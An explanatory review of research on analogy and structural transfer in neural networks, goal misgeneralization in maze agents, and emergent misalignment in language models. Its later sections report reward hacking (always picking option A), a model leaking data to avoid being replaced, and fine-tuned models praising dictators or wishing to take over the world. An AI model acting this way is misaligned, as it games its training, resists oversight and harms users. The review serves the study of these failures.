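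Unrelated domains almost never match exactly, so Shokri measures the mismatch by comparing two outcomes. The first comes from taking an action in the source domain and relabeling the result. The second comes from relabeling the starting state and the action, then taking that action in the target domain. The structural mismatch ε is the largest gap between the two outcomes over all states and actions.

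The model may also be wrong about the source. If its largest error there is δ, and relabelling can stretch distances by at most a factor s, then its error after one step in the target is at most

E = sδ + ε

Over several steps, earlier errors can grow or shrink. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most L, the total error after H steps is at most

E × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

For example, suppose δ is 0.02, ε is 0.03 and s is 1, so E is 0.05. After ten steps, the limit is about 0.10 if L is 0.5, 0.50 if L is 1, and about 5.7 if L is 1.5. The harm from the same mismatch can therefore vary greatly between systems.

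These bounds rest on strong assumptions. The model has to be accurate for every state and action in the source, including rare ones, L and s have to be finite, and the relabelling has to be reversible wherever the model uses it. Most importantly, a small mismatch limits the error of a model that uses the right relabelling, but doesn't guarantee that a model will find it. Lin and colleagues' graph and prose problems match almost perfectly once a solver sees the correspondence, yet models trained on graphs still failed on prose.

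A large mismatch does not prove that transfer will fail either, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. Shokri also predicts that the benefit of transfer shrinks as the mismatch between domains grows. The proposed test is to train a model on driving scenes and see whether this helps it predict a financial market's order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Strong transfer between domains with almost nothing in common would count against the theory.

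The formula for prediction error also contains no term for rewards. Two domains could respond identically to actions but reward different outcomes. A model could then predict the target perfectly, but an agent that used it with the source's rewards would competently pursue the wrong goal. Shokri derives a limit on how much value an agent loses by acting on a transferred model, but that limit uses the target's rewards, so it doesn't cover this case.

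## What happens inside a model when structure transfers?

A model trained on graph problems can fail on the same problems written in prose, and we can't tell why from its score. The model may never have represented the two versions as similar, or it may have represented the similarity but not used it. To distinguish these cases, researchers study the vectors (lists of numbers) inside the model. Each token starts as one vector, its embedding. The layers then update that vector, partly through attention, which carries information from one token's position to another's.

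### Two sets of entities with the same relations

Nobody knows exactly which relations appeared in a language model's pretraining data. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small transformers, the type of network that modern language models use, on data about an invented world.

The world has 20 entities in two sets of ten. In the first set, every entity links to each of the other nine, and each link is labeled with a relation drawn at random from 10,000. The second set has the same links with the same labels, so if relation 512 leads from A1 to A2, it also leads from B1 to B2.

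The network trains on three kinds of facts. Some give a single link, such as "A1, relation 512, A2". Others chain two links, giving a starting point, two relations and the entity they lead to. The third kind gives a correspondence, such as "A1, f, B1", where f always means "the counterpart of". The researchers held back a tenth of the chained facts and a tenth of the correspondences for testing. To complete a held-out correspondence such as "A2, f", the network has to infer that B2 has the same place in the second web as A2 has in the first. It can infer this from the links, because relation 512 leads from A1 to A2 and from B1, A1's counterpart, to B2.

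This task is easier than most real analogies. The symbol f cues the network to look for a counterpart, much as a hint prompted students to use the fortress story. When the researchers removed the symbol, analogy still emerged, but accuracy levelled off at a lower value. Both sets also use identical labels for their relations, whereas someone solving the tumour problem has to see that marching soldiers and passing rays do the same thing. The task therefore tests transfer to new entities, but not to new words for the relations.

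### When analogy appears and when it is lost

The default network had one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. Networks first memorized the training facts, then learned to complete new chains, and only later inferred new correspondences by analogy. Adding entities delayed analogy much more than it delayed chaining.

Each default run had ten correspondences and tested a tenth of them, which is a single analogy. The reported results are coarse because they average only three runs. However, analogy also emerged in versions with 100 entities, where the test sets were larger.

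Many changes to the training prevented analogy but not chaining. With only 100 relations, analogy never appeared. About 36 pairs of links in each set would then share a label by chance, compared with fewer than one pair with 10,000 relations, so a label is a much poorer clue to which entities it connects. Analogy also failed when the researchers held back 90% of the correspondences or removed many of the links. When they randomly replaced some labels in the second set, so that the two webs no longer matched exactly, accuracy fell as the mismatch grew.

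Weight decay shrinks a network's weights during training. Small amounts (0.01 and 0.1) made analogy appear earlier, while a value of 1 prevented it, although chaining still worked.

With 1,000 relations, some networks learned the analogy and then gradually lost it as training continued. Weight decay was off, so it can't have been the cause. The researchers suggest that fitting the training facts more closely disrupted the arrangement of vectors that the analogy depended on. Someone who tested such a network only at the end of training would wrongly conclude that it had never learned the analogy.

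Networks of width 64, meaning 64 numbers in each vector, almost never learned the analogy. Those of width 128 and 256 were more likely to learn it, but those of width 512 had more difficulty. Chaining, by contrast, improved steadily with size.

Deeper networks also did worse at first, apparently because of the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. They did well at better-chosen rates. The researchers warn that the poor results may reflect the training settings rather than the architecture. They did not repeat this check for wider networks, so the same explanation may apply there. The width results show that extra size does not guarantee analogy when the other settings stay fixed, but they are weak evidence that large models are worse at it.

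### Alignment and an added vector

Minegishi and colleagues explain the networks' success in two steps. During training, the embeddings of corresponding entities move into matching positions. The network then gets from an entity to its counterpart by adding a vector for f:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

Attention carries the entity's vector to the position of f, where the network adds it to the vector already there.

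To measure the first step, the researchers used Dirichlet energy, which is low when connected items have similar vectors:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector of entity i, and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² is the squared distance between the vectors of entities i and j. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two entities correspond and 0 otherwise, so only distances between corresponding entities count.

Suppose there are four entities with vectors of two numbers each, and the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planet to the electron.

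| Entity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Planet | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Nucleus | (3, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Electron | (0, 3) | (4, 1) |

Before training, the squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25 from sun to nucleus and 4² + 3² = 25 from planet to electron. The sum counts each pair in both directions, so the energy is 2 × (25 + 25) = 100. After training, both squared distances are 1 and the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Adding the vector (0, 1) now takes the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron.

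Low energy does not guarantee that one vector will work for every pair. If the electron were at (4, −1), the energy would still be 4, but the planet would need the vector (0, −1) and the sun (0, 1). The researchers therefore also measured whether the step from each entity to its counterpart pointed in the same direction as f. This agreement rose together with accuracy, whereas the energy had fallen substantially before accuracy improved. In the networks that later lost the analogy, the energy rose again.

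Energy also depends on the size of the vectors. Halving every number in the "before" column would cut the energy from 100 to 25 without improving the arrangement. In training, vectors can keep growing after a network has learned the task, which raises the energy slightly even though performance is stable.

Most of this evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. A stronger test would be to rearrange the vectors directly and check whether the analogies fail.

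### Signs of alignment in pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by giving two Gemma 2 models a puzzle in their prompt. Item 1 has relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3. Item 6 has relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. If 1 corresponds to 6, what does 3 correspond to? The answer is 7.

In both models, the energy fell in the later layers while the probability of the correct answer rose. So the alignment that the small networks developed during training developed here from layer to layer, with no change to the weights. Llama models showed a similar pattern, as did the larger Gemma model on 868 multiple-choice analogy questions in ordinary language.

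The result depended heavily on notation. The smaller Gemma model gave the right answer a probability of 0.74 in the main version of the puzzle. Writing the same relations in the notation of the artificial task lowered this to 0.27, and the model preferred a wrong answer. Removing the markers around the item numbers lowered it to 0.09. The experiments on pretrained models also measured only the alignment of counterparts, so they don't show that these models apply the correspondence by adding a vector.

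### Why similar things come to share attributes

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of how training could produce such alignment. Suppose a model learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. If the shared use has given "chair" and "sofa" similar internal vectors, what the model learns about one will tend to apply to the other, so it will also call a chair furniture. These analogies start from a shared property, whereas structure-mapping theory prioritizes relations.

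The researchers proved that a simplified one-layer network draws the analogy if it learns all the facts together or learns the similarity first, but not if it learns that a sofa is furniture before it learns that sofas, like chairs, are used for resting. They tested this prediction by training GPT-2 on artificial facts and fine-tuning three other models on facts in ordinary language. The table shows how often each model drew the analogy.

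| Model | All facts together | Similarity first | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The proof partly assumes the effect of order, because it freezes the layer that aligns the vectors once the first phase of training ends. But GPT-2 had no such restriction and still failed. The other three models succeeded fairly often even in the worst order, perhaps because pretraining had already taught them that chairs and sofas, for example, are alike.

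Vector alignment only roughly predicts success. Llama did better when trained on similarity first than when trained on all the facts together, although its vectors were slightly less alike (0.80 against 0.82, where 1 means they point in the same direction). In Qwen-3-8B, the complete vectors did not clearly distinguish the three training orders. The expected pattern appeared when the researchers kept only the most active fifth of certain units, which is weaker evidence than a result from a measure fixed in advance.

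Chaining depended on similar details of the training data. GPT-2 learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C, but never inferred that A leads to C. When the training data also linked each B to itself, GPT-2 made the inference 99.7% of the time. The networks in the two-category task probably learned to chain more easily because their training included many complete chains.

Xu and colleagues count an analogy as successful even if its conclusion is false. In their theory, a mistaken attribute spreads through similar vectors just as a correct one does. A habit the developer did not intend might spread in the same way, but their experiments involved only facts.

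### Where analogies break down

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied where models fail on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the correct answer is "George Orwell". They tested three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They kept only analogies for which the model could not guess the answer without the first pair and knew both facts, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance.

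The researchers inserted each vector into another prompt that led the model to describe what the vector encoded. Information about the individual entities, such as Jane Austen, was present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but information about the relation, "author of", was much scarcer when it had failed.

The researchers then tried to repair the failures. Replacing the first pair with one from a correctly solved analogy, such as another book and its author, fixed 32% to 38% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the vector of the second entity ("Jane Austen") to the position of the word "as", which fixed another 26% to 38%. In these cases, the model seems to have encoded the relation but not moved it to the position where it was needed.

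The repairs are stronger causal evidence than a correlation would be, because changing a vector changed the answer. However, they covered only three relations, and the reported figures come from the best-performing pair of layers, so some of the successes may be due to trying many combinations.

Lee and colleagues also gave models a story and asked which of two others was analogous to it. The wrong option used nouns similar to those in the original. At each layer, they counted the pairs of tokens, one from each story, that were each other's closest match. In one analogous pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When models chose correctly, the original story had more of these matches with the analogous story. When they chose wrongly, it had more with the wrong option in most layers. This suggests that the similar nouns had misled the models, which a behavioural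 test would not show because it records only the choice.

### Information a model may not use

Researchers often search for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have found something other than what the researchers were looking for.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (*When Models Know More Than They Say*, 2026) used probes to find passages with parallel wording or ideas in Augustine's sermons. On a ranking scale from 0 to 1, a probe of a Llama 3 model scored 0.93, while Llama 3 models scored 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly. The models' internal representations seemed to contain far more information about these parallels than their answers did.

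But a program that used only the distance between passages scored 0.98, because parallel passages tend to be close together. The probe may have relied on the same cue. When the researchers asked the models directly, they shuffled the passages, which removed that cue. Probes therefore need baselines, as behavioural tests do.

On stories with the same moral, the Llama models scored low, at about 0.35, both when probed and when asked directly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when asked directly, so the low scores don't reflect a general limit of language models.

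### Objects, meanings and words

A model can represent both surface features and relations, and its answer may depend on which of the two influences it more. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures with the same pattern, such as small-large-small, and asked which of two other pictures belonged with them. One reused the objects without the pattern, and the other showed the pattern with new objects.

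Early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and later layers by their pattern. Changing the output of particular attention heads shifted the models' choices. Disabling the heads involved in relations hurt performance on ARC puzzles more than disabling random heads did. Models therefore seem to use these heads beyond this task.

Larger models generally chose the pattern more often. In the Gemma 4 family, the rate rose from 26% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest. This is further reason not to apply the width results from the artificial task to large pretrained models. Written reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 43% to 100%. Models that reasoned in writing could also reach the relational answer without relying on the relational heads, so finding one mechanism does not rule out others.

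Some internal mechanisms transfer best between relations with related meanings. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a copying error in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model becomes more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. For each of 19 relation types, they found 80 attention heads whose removal reduced the error, then tested whether removing the same heads also reduced it for other relations.

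Heads found on one relation worked best on that same relation, scoring 0.51 above the average for all the sets of heads tested on it. They scored 0.07 above average on relations in the same family, such as two kinds of part and whole, and 0.05 below average on relations in other families. Much of the mechanism was common to all the relations, since 75 of the 80 heads found in a joint search on all of them also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. The experiment tested copying, not analogy, so it bears on structural transfer only indirectly.

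*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that relational representations depend on particular words. Shu gave three small models prompts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and varied the two colors independently. In this design, the interaction is the part of a model's internal vector that depends on the combination of colors, such as whether they match.

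The main relational pattern carried over to new names. A single direction, found with one set of names, accounted for 80% to 89% of the corresponding pattern with others. The pattern carried over much less well to new words. Shu also used prompts that sorted words into categories, so that two people could match in category without sharing a word. When the words differed, the interaction's share of the measured variation fell from 5.5% to 0.5% in GPT-2 Small, from 48% to 6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 56% to 8% in Llama-3.2-1B. A classifier based on the original pattern still classified matches and mismatches correctly 64% of the time in Llama and 58% in Qwen, but did no better than chance in GPT-2.

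These models are small, and larger ones may represent relations more abstractly. Still, the artificial task could not have revealed this weakness, because both of its sets used the same relation labels.

A representation that transfers may still have different effects in different situations. Shu added the same relational vector to Qwen2.5's internal state in two kinds of prompt. The vector strengthened the model's preference for the color of the person in question in one kind of prompt and weakened that preference in the other. Both effects were tiny, but their opposite signs mean that finding the same vector in two situations isn't enough to predict what the model will do in both. The same caution applies to internal features that researchers have tied to misalignment.

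## Can the goal an agent pursues in new situations be predicted from its training?

Researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal vectors, so some try to predict them from its training. Developers know which situations they trained the model on and what they rewarded. But if different goals would call for the same behaviour in training, this information is not enough to predict which one the model will pursue in new situations.

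### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formally defines goal misgeneralization. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals when the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal for both. An agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the intended goal in training, but in new situations is optimal for another goal and does very badly on the intended one. Few real agents are optimal for any goal, so experimenters look for high skill instead.

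In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The goals "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" therefore earn the same reward in training. They lead to different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. An agent with the wrong goal can perform as well in that environment as one with the right goal, so nothing in the method excludes it. This shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods produce some of these agents more readily than others, so predicting an agent's goal requires knowing which goals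 the method is more likely to produce.

### Agents that choose between colored shapes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question in small mazes. Each maze was an 8×8 grid with one goal object, such as a red cross, and the agent saw the maze as an image. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it. Each object was one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring).

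Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained one copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, making 108 agents. To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 runs. The tests added a new color and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs.

Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the formula behind chess ratings:

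probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

An agent should choose an object about 76% of the time over one that scores 200 points less. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs that weren't near-ties, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent. This doesn't show that the agents represented goals internally, since an agent that moved towards whatever looked most like its training object would also be consistent.

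Shape usually mattered more than color, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Early goals could also block later ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animal experiments. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

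### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with 10 hidden numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by its color and shape. The tests involve four colors and six shapes, so there are 10 features.
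2. Give each feature a value, calculated from the hidden numbers. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its color and its shape.
3. Convert the value into the probability that the agent reaches the object when it is alone in a maze: p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
4. Adjust the hidden numbers in small steps to increase the objective J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).
5. For the next training stage, keep the numbers and repeat the process with the new goal.

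The first part of the objective favours reaching the goal. The second part, the entropy, is largest when p is one half, so it keeps p below 1, which allows for agents that do not always succeed. J increases with p at the rate 1 − τv, so training stops raising the goal's value when v reaches 1/τ. The best fit to the data had τ = 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and a success rate of about 81%.

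Each stage of training therefore raises the goal's value to 1.43. The goal's two features share this increase in proportion to their salience. In the fitted model, salience is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. The table shows the resulting values, assuming that all features start at zero, training runs to the end, and learning about one feature does not affect the others.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
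|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 because it is red. Of the remaining 0.63 to be gained, the cross shape gets 8.9/13.4, or 0.42, and red gets the other 0.21. The cross shape would have reached 0.95 without the early goal, so the early goal has blocked the later one. The diamond's value also persists, because the second stage doesn't lower it. The fitted model also includes effects between features, which change the cross shape's values from 0.42 and 0.95 to 0.36 and 0.97.

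### How good the predictions are

To test the method more widely, Brown and Young trained another 190 agents, for a total of 298. The new agents' training mazes also contained distractors, objects that earned no reward. They used a single set of 57 fitted parameters for all the agents.

The table shows prediction error (KL divergence), which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the agents' choices exactly. For the first column of results, the researchers held back a quarter of the training sequences at a time and fitted the method to the rest. For the other columns, they fitted it only to simpler kinds of training and predicted the results of more complicated kinds.

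| Method | Held-back sequences | Two stages, predicted from one | Distractors, predicted from none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092. On held-out sequences, the method closed about 78% of the gap between the error from guessing and 0.092, without using any of the agent's choices. It also predicted the results of two-stage training fairly well when given only examples of one-stage training.

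An agent's earlier goals clearly mattered, because predictions from the last stage alone were much worse. The order of the goals added little overall, but Brown and Young found that it made a large difference when the two goals shared a feature. They acknowledge that their method may not fully capture this effect.

The researchers trained only one agent for each sequence, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. The held-back sequences also used the same features, mazes and type of network as the others. The method can therefore predict the effect of a new sequence of familiar goals, but nobody has shown that it can predict that of an unfamiliar kind of goal.

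### Training on situations that separate the goals

Developers may be able to prevent an agent from learning a wrong goal without predicting what that goal would be, by training it in situations where the wrong goal would earn less reward than the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a method called minimax regret on a simulated mouse searching for cheese. An adversary picks the mazes where the mouse's reward falls furthest below the best possible, a shortfall known as regret.

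Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available mazes. Nobody has to know in advance what the wrong goal might be, but the adversary must be able to find mazes that reveal it, and the reward in those mazes must be correct. In the code example, an adversary might find the programs with subtle bugs, but the engineer would then reward the wrong answers.

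The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that had learned to value the keys themselves would collect far more keys than it needed.

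In the corner and key tasks, ordinary training on random mazes reliably taught the mouse the intended goal only when about 10% of the mazes separated the goals. In the dish task, the figure was about 1%, and in CoinRun, 2% was enough. Because the percentage varies by task, developers can't rely on a single figure.

The adversaries needed fewer mazes that separated the goals. In the corner task, all of them worked when only 1% of the mazes did so. The simpler adversaries stored and reused mazes with high regret, so they failed when mazes that separated the goals were too rare to turn up. A more advanced adversary also edited mazes, and it could prevent misgeneralization even when none of the original training mazes separated the goals, provided its edits could create mazes that did.

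The method also failed when the adversary's estimate of regret was wrong. The best possible reward is usually unknown, so the adversary used the highest reward the agent had obtained in each maze. In the task with keys and chests, the agent was unlikely to do well by chance in a maze with few chests, so this estimate was too low, and the editing version did worse than ordinary random training. When the researchers supplied the true best reward, the editing version did well on all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. A program can calculate the best reward in a small maze, but not in most real tasks.

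Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable AI systems should also make better adversaries. If so, greater capability could help correct wrong goals as well as spread them.

### Surface features and relations

The agents' preferences in Brown and Young's mazes depended on color and shape, which are surface features. Earlier research found that image networks of this kind tend to rely on shape more than color, so the ranking may not apply to other systems.

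The experiment could not show whether relational structure has a similar influence, because none of the goals was relational. An example of a relational goal is reaching the odd one out among several objects. An object's value would then depend on the other objects in the scene and would no longer be the sum of fixed values for its color and shape. Brown and Young note that their assumption of additive values may fail for goals with more complex structure.

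Language models are also very different from small networks that start with random weights. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda from the same project, describes scaling the approach to language models as its main current uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that simple scores can summarize a language model's choices. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) scored 14 goals and 18 harms using comparisons that never paired a goal with a harm. These scores explained more than half of the variation in how models resolved the 252 possible conflicts between a goal and a harm. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and harm directly to the conflicts raised this to 81%. But the models received their goals in prompts, so the study does not show which goals training would produce.

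### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin experiment to language models. They turned 1,266 mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. Reinforcement learning therefore rewarded solving the problem and choosing A equally. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same questions with the options shuffled.

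On 135 new questions with shuffled options, many of the models kept choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly learned to solve the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time.

The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut of choosing A. Models first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. In the early stages, they had no space to reason before answering, so choosing A was much easier than solving the problem.

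Some models could still do the mathematics. In one question about the prices of juice boxes, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of $2, then chose option A, which was $3. Correct reasoning was followed by a wrong choice in 19% of this model's answers according to a check that compared numbers, and in 66% according to another language model acting as judge. The true rate is uncertain, but even the lower figure shows that the model had often kept the skill without using it to choose its answer.

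The habit also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. If killing had been listed only as option A, this would have looked like a preference for harm. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A.

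This result comes from one question, and most larger models rarely chose the harmful option. Still, it shows how a habit can spread widely without any transfer of relational structure, since the mathematics problems and the career question shared only their multiple-choice format.

### Which policy gets a head start

Reward cannot decide between two goals that earn the same amount, but a model's existing tendencies can. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a model as a mixture of policies, each with a weight wᵢ and an average training reward rᵢ. In their idealized account, the policies stay fixed and reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Each weight depends on an underlying score, which changes at the rate

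wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture)

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. If two policies earn the same top reward, the one with the larger weight increases its lead as long as worse policies remain. For example, if "solve the problem" starts with a weight of 0.3 and "choose A" with 0.2, the score for solving initially rises 1.5 times as fast.

This might explain why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, if they were more inclined to solve the problems from the start. Mishra and colleagues did not test this, and Llama 3.1 8B is a possible counterexample. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, so it learned the shortcut even though it could solve most of the problems.

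Barzdukas and colleagues tested their account by building two policies into Gemma 3 1B. Every question began with the label A or B. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning on examples of both, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A. The model always took on the role of Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were otherwise identical. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The model still had the ability to answer the questions it got wrong, since Alice and Bob needed the same knowledge.

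The experiment shows that training can select between existing policies, with large effects on behavior in situations outside the training data. It does not show how often this happens naturally, because the researchers deliberately built in the two policies and gave them names and labels that made them easy to tell apart.

### Preferring cream cheese for different reasons

Li and colleagues studied more abstract goals. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. Before this fine-tuning, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values.

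The first model's answers then favored affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second model's answers became more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had weaker effects, so the fine-tuning on cheese statements also contributed. As in the mazes, the result depended on the whole sequence of training.

This is closer to structural transfer than a habit of choosing A is, because cheap cheese and cheap transport have little in common on the surface. But the documents stated the general value explicitly, so the models may have learned to apply a rule they had read rather than infer it from the cheese preferences.

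Li and colleagues used the same approach to discourage harmful behaviour. In their tests, a model managing a company's email discovered that it might be replaced and could take harmful actions, such as leaking data, to prevent this. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations. With documents explaining the intended principles, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With much more of this fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

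Early training does not always have such a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model that became less aligned after training on documents about misaligned AI, but only in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training, and it did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. OpenAI used different documents from Li and colleagues, so the results do not conflict. But early goals that persist in a small maze agent after one more stage of training may not survive the much longer training of a modern language model.

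## How does behaviour learned in one domain spread to others in language models?

The habit of choosing option A spread from mathematics to other subjects, but it only affected multiple-choice questions. Harmful behaviour can spread much more widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a wish to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

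### From insecure code to harmful answers

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this gap suggests the choice of questions inflated the 20% figure.

A copy trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. In another control, the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This control resembles half of a crossed design, because the code stayed the same while the relation between the user and the model changed. In the original data, the model gives flawed code to a user who doesn't know about the flaw,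 while in the course version, the user wants the flaw. The result suggests the model had learned something about this relation and not just about code.

The course version does not always lower the rate of misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version.

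The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers in every domain caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

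However, training on good answers may sometimes cause misalignment too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Comparing a model trained on harmful content with the same model before fine-tuning could therefore overstate the effect of that content.

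Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 openly available models, both very large, became misaligned in both of their training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, so it is hard to tell from an overall rate what has spread.

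### Why a broad lesson can be easier to learn

Narrow training can also spread traits unrelated to harm. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century even in conversations about other topics, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

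The researchers propose that this happens because a broad hypothesis can be simpler for a model than a narrow one. The hypothesis "It is the nineteenth century" accounts for all the bird names. Limiting it to conversations about birds would account for them equally well, but would add an exception that isn't needed to fit the training data.

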